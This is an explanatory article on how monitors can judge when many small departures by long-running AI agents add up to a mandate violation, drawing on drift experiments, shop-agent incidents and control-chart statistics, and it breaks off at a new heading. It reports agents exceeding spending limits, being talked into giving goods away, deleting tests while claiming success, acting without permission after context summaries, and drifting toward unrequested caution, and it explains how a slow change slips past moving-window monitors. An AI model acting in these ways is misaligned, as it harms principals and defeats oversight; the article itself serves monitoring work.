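# Deciding when many small departures from a mandate add up to a violation

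## Mandates, departures and monitors

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment system. Companies now give agents jobs that last for weeks or months. During such a job, an agent takes thousands of actions under one set of instructions, and it can move away from those instructions in steps so small that nobody would object to any one of them. Whoever checks on the agent has to decide whether the small steps together violate the instructions, and when to raise the problem.

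### Agents that work for weeks

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program executes the actions named in the text and returns the results to the model, which then picks the next action. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper uses "run" or "session" for one execution of the loop, from the first prompt to the final answer.

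A long job consists of many runs with gaps between them. Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes an agent that spends most of its time asleep. An event wakes it, and it completes a task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods.

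Agents already do long jobs. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. In another project, Claude agents built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run, over roughly 2,000 sessions. Anthropic suggests that well-defined projects of this sort may need human oversight only occasionally, which would leave no person watching for most of the job.

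### What a mandate contains

A mandate is what a principal has told or authorised an agent to do, including the limits. The principal is the person or body that gave the mandate and can change it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) lists a mandate's contents as goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, and adds that the principal must be able to revoke the whole mandate.

Software can enforce some of this. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a standard for purchases by agents, a user who will be absent at the time of purchase approves a set of constraints beforehand, and other parties to the transaction check the purchase against them. The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a list of allowed payees, a range for any single payment and a total budget. A program can check the range by looking at the current payment alone, but to check the budget it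 has to keep a running total. The nth payment goes through only if a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B, where each a is a payment and B is the budget. With the limits used in the specification's examples, $100.50 for one payment and $1,000 overall, an agent could make ten payments of $95, but an identical eleventh would fail. Payments are easy to add up because they share a unit, which most other kinds of departure from a mandate lack.

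Software permissions also leave out much of a mandate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a standard permission to read files, which doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents matter for it, who may receive them or when the task is complete. An agent can therefore stay within every technical permission and still act outside its mandate.

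The rest is in written instructions and unwritten expectations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, calls the unwritten expectations "background desiderata", which are standards that a principal holds without stating them and might not mention even if asked about the goal. For instance, someone who wants code fixed probably expects to get it back in the same programming language.

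Lawyers have dealt with the same gap for human agents. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent's authority covers whatever it can reasonably understand as necessary for the task, even if the principal never mentioned it. In their example, an agent has up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. If the post has been unreliable, the agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service. If the agent spends $150 and this turns out to exceed its authority, it owes the principal the extra $50. Overspending by $2 would be the same kind of act, but few principals would try to recover the money.

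### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company has an agent buy its workshop supplies. Under a one-page written mandate the agent must keep parts and consumables above their minimum levels, buy only from twelve approved suppliers, and pay no more than $500 for an order. The purchasing manager is the principal. She also expects, without having written it down, that the agent will not split a $900 order into two halves to bring each one under the cap. She has left the cap out of the payment software, because a hard stop would block the occasional urgent order that she would want to go through. (It would not catch the split order anyway, since each half costs $450.)

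A departure is one action that falls outside the mandate or strains it, even slightly. This agent places 200 orders a month, and its departures include an order at $506, a box of gloves bought from an unlisted shop when the approved supplier had run out, and an occasional split order.

| Month | Orders | Departures | Share of orders | Departures so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4 |
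| 2 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 10 |
| 3 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 18 |
| 4 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 28 |
| 5 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 40 |

Each departure is trivial alone, and even in the fifth month 188 of the 200 orders follow the mandate exactly. But the monthly rate of departures has tripled, and the agent has now departed from its mandate 40 times in 1,000 orders.

### What a monitor sees

A monitor is a person, program or model that reads an agent's record and can object. The record, also called a trace or log, contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. The purchasing agent's record contains the low-stock notice, the quotes, the order and the supplier's confirmation.

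Monitors differ in how much of the record they review at once. In Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) checks each tool call so the user isn't prompted for permission, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it analyses the tool use and the model's internal reasoning, looks for behaviour that seems inconsistent with the user's intent, and sends suspicious cases to people.

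A check on each call can stop an action before it happens, and a review of the session can assess that action in context. But the purchasing agent's forty departures are spread over hundreds of runs, so a monitor can detect the rise only if it keeps its own count across runs.

Some facts never enter the record. If the manager agreed to a new supplier over the phone, the monitor will find the orders but no record of permission.

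### Departure, drift, alarm and violation

Drift is a lasting movement of behaviour away from the mandate, made up of many departures. An alarm is a detector's signal that behaviour has probably changed. It is based on statistical evidence, such as this month's orders no longer resembling earlier ones. A violation is a judgement that the agent has broken its mandate, by one act or by several taken together. To make that judgement, someone has to read the mandate and decide what it allows. An alarm can occur without a violation and vice versa, as five short cases show.

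One grave breach of a mandate is enough for a violation, without adding up smaller departures. An AI shop agent named Claudius started with $1,000 and was authorized to place orders of up to $80. Within days, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, reporters had talked it into approving the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which costs several times that limit. A monitor that waited for a trend before flagging such an order would let the losses grow.

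*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Vendo, an agent that had to procure items for people attending a conference. When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. These false records are departures, but they would be part of a drift only if they continued after the rush ended. A one-off slip can still do harm. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case where an agent deleted code branches after misreading an instruction, and another where an agent tried to run migrations, which alter how data is stored, on a live database.

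The purchasing agent is an example of slow drift. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of drift as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any single step. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found in its experiments that many current agents are vulnerable to it. In the example, an alarm is due at some point, but it is an open question whether the forty departures are also a violation.

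**A change the principal approved.** Suppose the manager adds three suppliers to the list in the third month, and a fifth of all orders go to them from then on. A detector that compares those orders with the earlier ones will correctly raise an alarm because behaviour has changed, but there is no violation, because the mandate changed first. Approvals therefore have to be recorded where the monitor can find them. The payments company Dakota, for example, accepts an amendment to a payment mandate only from a recognised signer.

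Approved changes can also add up to more than the principal intended. According to Dakota's documentation, when each payee has a separate budget, adding a payee can raise the total an agent can spend even though nobody has approved a larger amount. The company therefore requires an overall ceiling whenever a customer adds a payee.

**An agent can be off its mandate from the first day.** Suppose the agent has treated the $500 cap as a limit before delivery charges since its first order, and 6% of its orders exceed the cap each month as a result. Its behaviour never changed, so a change detector would find no drift, though there may well be a violation. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* attributes such cases to a gap between what the principal meant and what the agent understood, which carries into all later behaviour. In the fifth month, this agent has the same rate of departures as the agent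 that drifted, and only the earlier months distinguish them.

### Objecting too early and objecting too late

Before the monitor can base an objection on the forty departures, it needs a baseline to measure them against. Measured against the written mandate, the fifth month shows twelve breaches or near-breaches; measured against the fourth month, it shows an increase of two. The result also depends on how the monitor adds up the departures. It could count each as one, weight each by the harm it did, or give older ones less weight. The monitor must then distinguish a rising rate from a run of bad luck. Even if the rise is certainly real, the monitor still needs a test for when the total becomes a violation, and statistics alone can't provide one because they don't include the manager's view of what she authorised. Once the monitor has a view on all of this, it must decide when to raise it.

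A monitor objects too early if nothing has really changed or if the departures do not yet add up to anything the principal would mind, and too late if a real drift has gone on long enough to do harm or become settled practice.

The example shows that reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Suppose each of a sound agent's orders has a steady 2% chance of being a departure. By luck alone, the agent will produce six or more departures in about 21% of months. A manager who objects at six, the purchasing agent's count in its second month, would therefore also object to the sound agent two or three times a year. The sound agent would produce twelve or more departures in fewer than one month in a thousand, so a manager who waits for twelve will almost never object falsely. But by then the drifting agent has added thirty-six departures to its first four. Statisticians describe this trade-off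 using the average run length, the mean number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, the number of observations between a real change and the alarm.

These are timing errors, and they remain even if the monitor classifies every individual action correctly. Real monitors also misclassify individual actions. According to the security firm Backslash Security, Anthropic's figures show that the Claude Code classifier blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of those that went beyond what the user intended. If those rates carried over to purchasing, the monitor would flag roughly one proper order a month and miss two of the twelve departures in month five.

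Needless interruptions use up the principal's attention. Hyrax, a site for software developers, summarises figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. Users approved 97% of permission requests. In a test with dangerous commands mixed in, people blocked roughly 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Those people were answering approval requests, not reading objections about drift, but a manager warned about gloves every few weeks would probably tire in much the same way.

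Waiting causes problems that build up unnoticed. The company has paid for the goods and cannot easily send them back. The unlisted shops have become regular suppliers. After five months without complaints, the manager can less easily argue that the $500 cap was ever meant strictly.

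## How long-running agents come to depart from their instructions

The purchasing agent's departures rose by two a month. Experiments and field reports show drift taking several forms. An agent may follow a rule for weeks and then drop it from one action to the next, so that its rate of departures jumps. It may get worse gradually, so that the rate ramps up. Or it may settle at a steady rate that is higher than the principal wants. A detector that compares this week with last week will detect a jump, but it can easily miss a ramp and will miss a steady rate.

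The form a departure takes depends largely on its cause. The evidence so far suggests four causes: pressure from the agent's surroundings, imitation of an earlier record, loss of instructions when software condenses the agent's memory, and persuasion by the people the agent deals with.

### Pressure toward a competing goal

Much of the research builds on a simulated stock trader. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) made a language model the portfolio manager of an invented firm and gave it one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The goal was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads first. The agent then received stakeholder emails and news stories arguing for the opposite goal, but none contained an order to switch.

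The researchers measured the share of its available money that the agent put into stocks that suited its goal. The drift score is s₀ − s₁, where s₀ is that share in a run without pressure and s₁ is the share in a run with pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2.

Arike and colleagues tested four models, with twenty runs per setting. When the prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal. A stricter prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything else, significantly lowered every model's scores. The best of the four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) in the hardest setting. The results are now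 dated, and the researchers advised against using the test on later models because it was already too easy for the best one.

Their score can also make a sudden change look gradual, because each quarter's figure covers all investments up to that point. Suppose an agent invests perfectly for ten quarters and then puts every dollar into the wrong stocks. With equal budgets each quarter, its score climbs from 0.09 in the eleventh quarter to 0.5 in the twentieth. *Inherited Goal Drift* replaced this with a score for the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent that recovers can return to zero.

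That study reran the trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. All of them showed zero or near-zero drift over thirty quarters of pressure to cut emissions, and only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted more.

Coding agents did worse in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), where each agent received twelve programming requests and one rule. In one version, the rule was to reuse a stored login for speed and skip a repeat security check. The code contained comments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's tip to a regulator's inquiry. GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose to 100% by the ninth request. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 followed the rule almost throughout, except in one Grok run, which broke it at every step.

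The agents mostly drifted toward protecting security and privacy. GPT-5 mini and Haiku readily gave up rules that conflicted with these values but kept rules that supported them. A monitor that looks only for dangerous actions would miss many of these departures, because the agents were being more careful than their instructions allowed. Grok was the exception. Under pressure, it broke its instructions by exporting customer records without anonymising them.

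GPT-5 mini's gradual rise is an average over ten runs, and the researchers scored each step as yes or no. Ten agents that each switched abruptly, at different moments, would produce much the same curve. Hostile comments also accumulated during each run, so the rise may reflect growing pressure more than the passage of time. The codebases were small, and the rules forced a choice between two options that is seldom so stark in real work.

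Repeated requests from a manager can be enough to make an agent depart from its instructions if nobody has written the limits down. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 contacts on file were eligible. Over a working day, the manager sent six messages asking for more recipients but never permitted the agent to relax a rule. When the system prompt stated who was eligible, the agent (running on a DeepSeek model) emailed ineligible contacts in 4 of 15 runs. When the prompt described the job only in general terms, it did so in 13 of 15, and in the worst run it emailed 220 people. The abstract gives two runs instead of four for the stated limits, but in the results section that figure comes from a shorter test with three messages.

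The agent's searches ignored its limits before its emails did. Even with the limits stated, it ran at least one search that ignored a limit in each of the fifteen runs. A monitor that checks searches would therefore give a warning before any harm, but it would also flag eleven runs in which the agent never contacted anyone it shouldn't have.

### Imitation of an earlier record

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, and for an agent deep into a job, much of that text is a record of its own actions. Arike and colleagues tested whether this contributes to drift by having agents pursue profit as a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its new investments in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to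 sell all of its old stocks.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions could not explain it. They then kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The agent drifted more when its history contained more of these strings, as one would expect from a model that copies its past behaviour. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

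In a stronger test, *Inherited Goal Drift* let GPT-4o-mini trade for thirty quarters, during which it drifted, and then gave the record to a newer model for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure when they started fresh, drifted further as soon as they took over GPT-4o-mini's record. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A model's obedience to its system prompt did not predict its resistance to inherited drift. Qwen3-235B followed its system prompt well when a user's message directly contradicted it, yet was among the models most prone to inherit drift.

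Inherited drift tends to start at a handover, when a company upgrades the model behind an agent or one agent picks up another's work. The departure can then grow over time, as it did with Qwen3-235B, or hold steady. In a variant where GPT-4o-mini had first spent 32 quarters on a temporary goal, most of its successors invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable stocks. A monitor that counts only wrong actions would miss this failure to sell.

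The researchers also tested what agents do when the principal changes the mandate. They ran an agent for fifteen quarters with profit as its goal, then rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions and let it continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models, and almost no run ended up in between. When an agent carries on, the situation is the reverse of the case where the purchasing manager approves new suppliers. The mandate has changed but the behaviour hasn't, so a detector that monitors only behaviour raises no alarm.

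These results come from one record of drift per setting, ten runs or fewer per model, and goals that allowed no compromise. They also vary with the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, nearly all the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably.

### Instructions lost in a summary

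A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding software usually has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule that exists nowhere else, the agent continues working without it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, isolated the effect of summarising an agent's history, using nine scenarios and seven models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each scenario stated a rule, added routine work until the software condensed the history, and ended with a request that the model could meet only by breaking the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in view. After a single summary, the models broke it in 30% of sessions. Chen then had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 summarised sessions.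 The models being tested broke the rule in none of the 18 sessions where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

Violations of general safety norms rose by only 6 percentage points after a summary, because models have learned many of these norms in training. Violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 points. One of these rules was a $100 limit on purchases, similar to the purchasing agent's $500 cap. Rules decayed when they were in a user's message, but not when they were in a system prompt that the software preserved. The purchasing manager's one-page mandate is therefore probably safe if it is in the system prompt, but a limit she adds in a chat message is not.

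An agent running on GLM-5.1 broke organisation-specific rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. When Chen's software copied the rules back in after every summary, using about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero.

An agent that loses a rule when its context is summarised changes abruptly, but the average over many agents can look gradual. Suppose each summary has a 30% chance of dropping a rule, and nothing restores it. After n summaries, the share of agents without the rule is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which gives 30%, 51%, 66% and 76% for the first four. Chen found violations in 78% of sessions after four rounds of summarising, which would fit this kind of process. A monitor usually follows one agent, so the change it detects is likely to be abrupt.

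Chen kept the summaries short and ended every session with a temptation, so the 30% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens at work. Other experiments support the same mechanism. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their limits when the summary included them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out. One summary recorded that a service needed restoring and that an earlier version was available, but omitted that the release owner had to approve the switch. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to suggest emails to delete and wait for permission. After a summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions (30%), and the summary had left out the instruction to wait in 28 of them.

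*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied longer and more realistic work. Agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. Some of the increase over time could be because more of the later summaries came from GPT models, which summarised often and lost more rules.

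But the agents in the study by Salle and colleagues began to cheat before the first summary, so lost rules did not explain why they started. They faced temptation from the start, whereas Chen's agents faced it only after the rule was gone. A missing rule can be enough to cause a violation, but agents also break rules they can still read.

Salle and colleagues also checked 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work, but only 6% of those about what to build. That low loss may explain why the newest models score so well on keeping to their goals. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) had agents build browser games over roughly a thousand model calls, with several summaries during the work. GPT-6 Astra stayed on its goal 100% of the time, and all models scored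 between 96% and 100%. Toward the end of large games, another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, followed its original plan less closely, at 91.4%, but nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, typically because the scope had grown with approval. These scores do not measure whether agents remember their limits, which summaries are more likely to omit.

### Persuasion by customers

Determined customers can talk an agent out of its rules, as they did with Claudius, the shop agent that bought reporters a PlayStation. Joanna Stern, who ran it in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, describes this in a report carried by To Vima. Claudius was strict about its rules while only a few colleagues could write to it. Then nearly seventy journalists joined the channel. One used more than 140 messages to talk it into a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another cited an invented company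 rule and demanded that it stop charging, and every price fell to zero.

A week into the test, Anthropic installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its boss. Prices returned to normal for a while. Then the first journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended all for-profit sales. After some discussion, both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

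*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an agent gradually moving away from its profit goal. But the prices moved in jumps, and only the persuasion in the chat built up gradually. A monitor that tracked only transactions would have given no warning, while one that read the messages could have detected someone trying to persuade the agent for hours.

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that Claudius gave way because its context window had filled up. Evidence from a simulated version of the business casts some doubt on this. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, capable models turned a profit in most simulated runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered, with no clear link to how full the window was. The simulated collapses may have had triggers other than forged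 board minutes, so they don't settle what happened in the newsroom. In its account of the project's second phase, Anthropic attributed many of the agents' problems to their training to be helpful, which made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The shop in Anthropic's office had a milder and more persistent version of the problem. An employee asked Claudius, the agent running the shop, why it gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Anthropic reported after the first phase that Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The departures stayed at a steady level except for a brief dip after the complaint.

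After Seymour Cash joined the office shop, the departures from instructions took a different form. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Seymour approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, both of which gave up all the revenue. A monitor that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs has since moved on to AI-run stores and cafes, where such leniency would cost more.

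### Drift in incident records and everyday use

Slow drift accounts for a small share of publicly recorded agent failures. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by what had gone wrong between people and agents. They classed 56 (8%) as accumulated behavioural drift, and 13 of those involved agents that worked largely on their own. By comparison, in 261 incidents an agent exceeded the user's request within a single task.

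These numbers are counts of reported cases, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as rates. Drift is probably underreported because it seldom produces a single incident that would make the news. The category also includes cases other than drift from a mandate, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users steered into racist abuse within sixteen hours, and ChatGPT addressing people by first names they had never given it.

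Drift does not always keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models strayed over many turns of conversation, in rewriting tasks and in a standard test of customer-service dialogues. The divergence levelled off and then fluctuated around a stable value, which reminders could shift. If agents at work behave similarly, a rising rate of departures will not necessarily keep rising, and a plateau does not mean the problem is over.

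Some steady departures come from contradictory records rather than from the agent. In Voroshilov's runs without any pressure, the firm could not prove the eligibility of about 10% of recipients because their duplicate records conflicted, even though the agent had searched correctly. A monitor would have to subtract such cases before measuring drift.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a language model to check about 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success. One agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not get to work. Severe cases made up 1.8% of sessions in a public collection, but 0.1% in Transluce's own. The corresponding rates for weakening oversight without permission, for instance by merging code that nobody had approved,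 were 1.9% and 0.0%.

Rates per session cannot show whether any one agent was getting worse, and the two collections differ in too many ways for us to tell what caused the gap between them. But the gap matters when deciding what rate a monitor should treat as normal. If Transluce had used the public figure of 1.8% for its own agents, their rate of severe overstatement could have risen more than tenfold before it looked unusual.

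## The original mandate or recent behaviour as the reference point

Suppose the monitor flags the purchasing agent whenever its share of departures is more than 1.5 percentage points above a reference. The share rises by 1 point a month, so the monitor never flags the agent if the reference is the previous month. If the reference is the first month, the monitor flags the agent in the third month, when the share is 2 points higher.

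*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of drift detection, distinguishes several kinds of reference window. A fixed window keeps the same data until someone resets it. A sliding window stays the same length and moves forward as data arrive. A growing window keeps its starting point and includes everything since. The table applies these three to the purchasing agent and shows how many points each month is above its reference.

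| Month | Share of departures | Above the previous month (sliding) | Above the mean of all earlier months (growing) | Above the first month (fixed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 6% | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

The growing window flags the drift in month four, a month later than the fixed one.

### How a moving reference loses a slow drift

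If xₙ is the share in month n, the monthly rises add up to the total rise: (x₂ − x₁) + (x₃ − x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − x₁. A monitor that allows each monthly rise separately also allows their sum, whatever its size. At 1.5 points a month, an agent could go from 2% to 20% over a year without being flagged.

A longer sliding window helps somewhat. When the share rises by r points a month, the current month is r(w + 1)/2 points above the mean of the previous w months. With a three-month window, the purchasing agent is 2 points above the mean, which is enough to flag it. An agent drifting at half the speed would be only 1 point above the mean and would never be flagged, although a comparison with its first month would flag it in month five.

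Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, derive a limit on the same build-up in models that are repeatedly updated. Their method accepts an update only if the new model's choices stay close to the current model's. The permitted distance, κ, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a model earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, then after T accepted updates its average reward can differ from the original model's by at most √(Hκ₁/2) + … + √(Hκ_T/2). For a one-step task with κ = 0.02, each update adds 0.1 to that limit. After ten updates the limit is 1, the largest difference possible, so it no longer rules anything out. This is a worst case, since real changes may partly cancel out. Ariq and Shahid conclude that owners need a budget for the total change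 as well as for each update, and a stable model to compare against.

### How a fixed reference goes out of date

An agent that never changes its behaviour may stop being useful. Ariq and Shahid also ran a small test in which a simple classifier used smartphone sensor data to recognise activities such as walking in one group of people after another. A version frozen after the first group averaged 84.4% accuracy, and one that kept learning averaged 93.0%.

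*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests what happens to a monitor when agents have to keep learning. In its simulation, five agents running on GPT-4o mini asked each other for the answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of them changed over time. Agents that never replaced a stored answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten, no better than chance, so some change in behaviour was necessary.

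The researchers reduced the whole group's behaviour in each round to a single number and plotted it on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart raises an alarm when the number falls outside μ ± kσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a reference window and k sets how strict the chart is. With the window fixed at rounds 100 to 300, the number fell below the lower limit as the agents learned, and the chart raised repeated false alarms. With a window of the latest 200 rounds, the limits moved as the agents' behaviour changed, and the number mostly stayed inside them.

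But Helm and colleagues also prove that a moving window stops detecting a lasting shift once the shift fills the window. If behaviour shifts by δ and stays there, then after j rounds, j of the w observations in the window come from after the shift, so current behaviour differs from the window's mean by only about (1 − j/w)δ. After w rounds the difference is gone, and alarms return to their usual rate, about 0.27% of rounds for k = 3. A CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the evidence for a change, has the same weakness if its reference comes from a moving window, because it gathers evidence only while the shift is entering the window. Anyone can therefore evade a moving reference by changing slowly enough. With a fixed reference, a CUSUM adds up legitimate changes too, which brings back the false alarms.

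Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate change and catch every harmful drift. Their proof about the moving window assumes independent observations from a stable process. Their own simulation did not meet that assumption, but the mechanism doesn't seem to depend on it.

The simulation is weaker evidence against a fixed mandate than against a fixed description of behaviour. The chart recorded how the agents' answers changed but could not show whether a new answer was correct. When the manager adds three suppliers to the approved list, an old reference for the share of orders going to them becomes useless, but the share going outside the approved list need not change, provided the monitor uses the current list.

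Even a count of departures can go up for innocent reasons. If approved suppliers run out of stock more often in winter, the agent will buy from unlisted shops more often, and a monthly comparison with the first month will flag the increase until spring. The manager would probably want to know about this once, so that she can extend the list, but not every month.

The monitor can change as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the old baseline runnable and re-running at least a sample of it, to separate a change in the agent from a change in the evaluator. Suppose the company upgrades the model that reads the purchasing record, and the new model finds seven departures in the first month's record, where the old one found four. The reference should then be 3.5% instead of 2%, and part of the apparent drift comes from the change of monitor.

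Engineers also choose between the two kinds of reference by how much computing each needs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which looks for drift in e-commerce data, uses a moving reference for one dataset and a fixed one for another, partly because the fixed one needs much less computing.

### Why accountants have to use both

Accountants face the same choice when a company leaves small errors uncorrected for years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) addresses it with an example. A company records $20 in expenses every year for something it doesn't owe, so after five years its balance sheet shows a liability that is $100 too large. In each of the first four years, the company judged the error immaterial, meaning too small to affect a reasonable reader's judgement. In the fifth year, it again counts only that year's $20.

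That figure comes from the "rollover" method, which counts only the error that arose in the current year's income statement. The "iron curtain" method counts the full amount needed to correct the year-end balance sheet, regardless of when the error arose, and gives $100.

Under the rollover method, an error can grow until removing it would distort a whole year's profit. The SEC staff knew of companies that, having reached this point, concluded that the false item should stay on the balance sheet forever. The iron curtain method fails when the company does correct the error. If the company removes the whole $100 in the fifth year, the balance sheet is correct at year-end, so no error shows up under this method. But $80 of the correction belongs to earlier years, so the fifth year's expenses are $80 too low.

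The staff therefore require companies to calculate the error both ways and to adjust their accounts if either amount is material. If the $80 distortion would itself be material, the company has to correct the earlier years' statements, even though the error was immaterial in each of them. It can do so the next time it files those statements. (The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a rule of the Commission.)

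The rollover figure can also be the larger of the two. In the bulletin's other example, a company booked $110 of revenue a year too early, then did the same with $50 the next year. At the end of the second year, the balance sheet is wrong by $50, but that year's revenue is wrong by $60, because it leaves out the $110 booked the year before and includes $50 that belongs to the year after.

For an agent, comparing each month with the previous one resembles the rollover method, and comparing it with the first month resembles the iron curtain method. In month five, the purchasing agent's share is 1 point above month four's and 4 points above month one's. Suppose the manager then corrects the agent, and the share drops back to 2% in month six. Comparing month six with month one shows nothing unusual, but comparing it with month five shows a 4-point fall. The manager left the cap out of the software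 so that the agent could place urgent orders, so she would want to know about the fall if the agent has begun refusing them.

American law on weapons programmes also measures cost growth against two reference points, but it allows more growth over the older one. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), from Congress's audit office, explains the rules as they stood then. The Department of Defense had to notify Congress when a programme's unit cost had grown by at least 15% over its current baseline or 30% over its original one. If the growth reached 25% over the current baseline or 50% over the original, the department had to end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certified that it should continue.

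Congress added the original baseline in the defence act for fiscal year 2006. Until then, the department could avoid a breach by revising the baseline. For example, a programme whose cost grows by 14% before each revision never reaches 15% above its current baseline, but its total growth is just under 30% after two rounds, 48% after three and 69% after four. Growth of 69% is well past the point where the programme has to end or obtain a certificate. In the reports for 2005, the first to apply the new test, 13 of the 17 breaches were against original baselines.

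A wider tolerance for the older reference makes sense for agents too, because legitimate changes add up over time. With 1.5 points allowed from month to month and 2.5 points from the start, the monitor would flag the purchasing agent in month four.

### What may reset the reference

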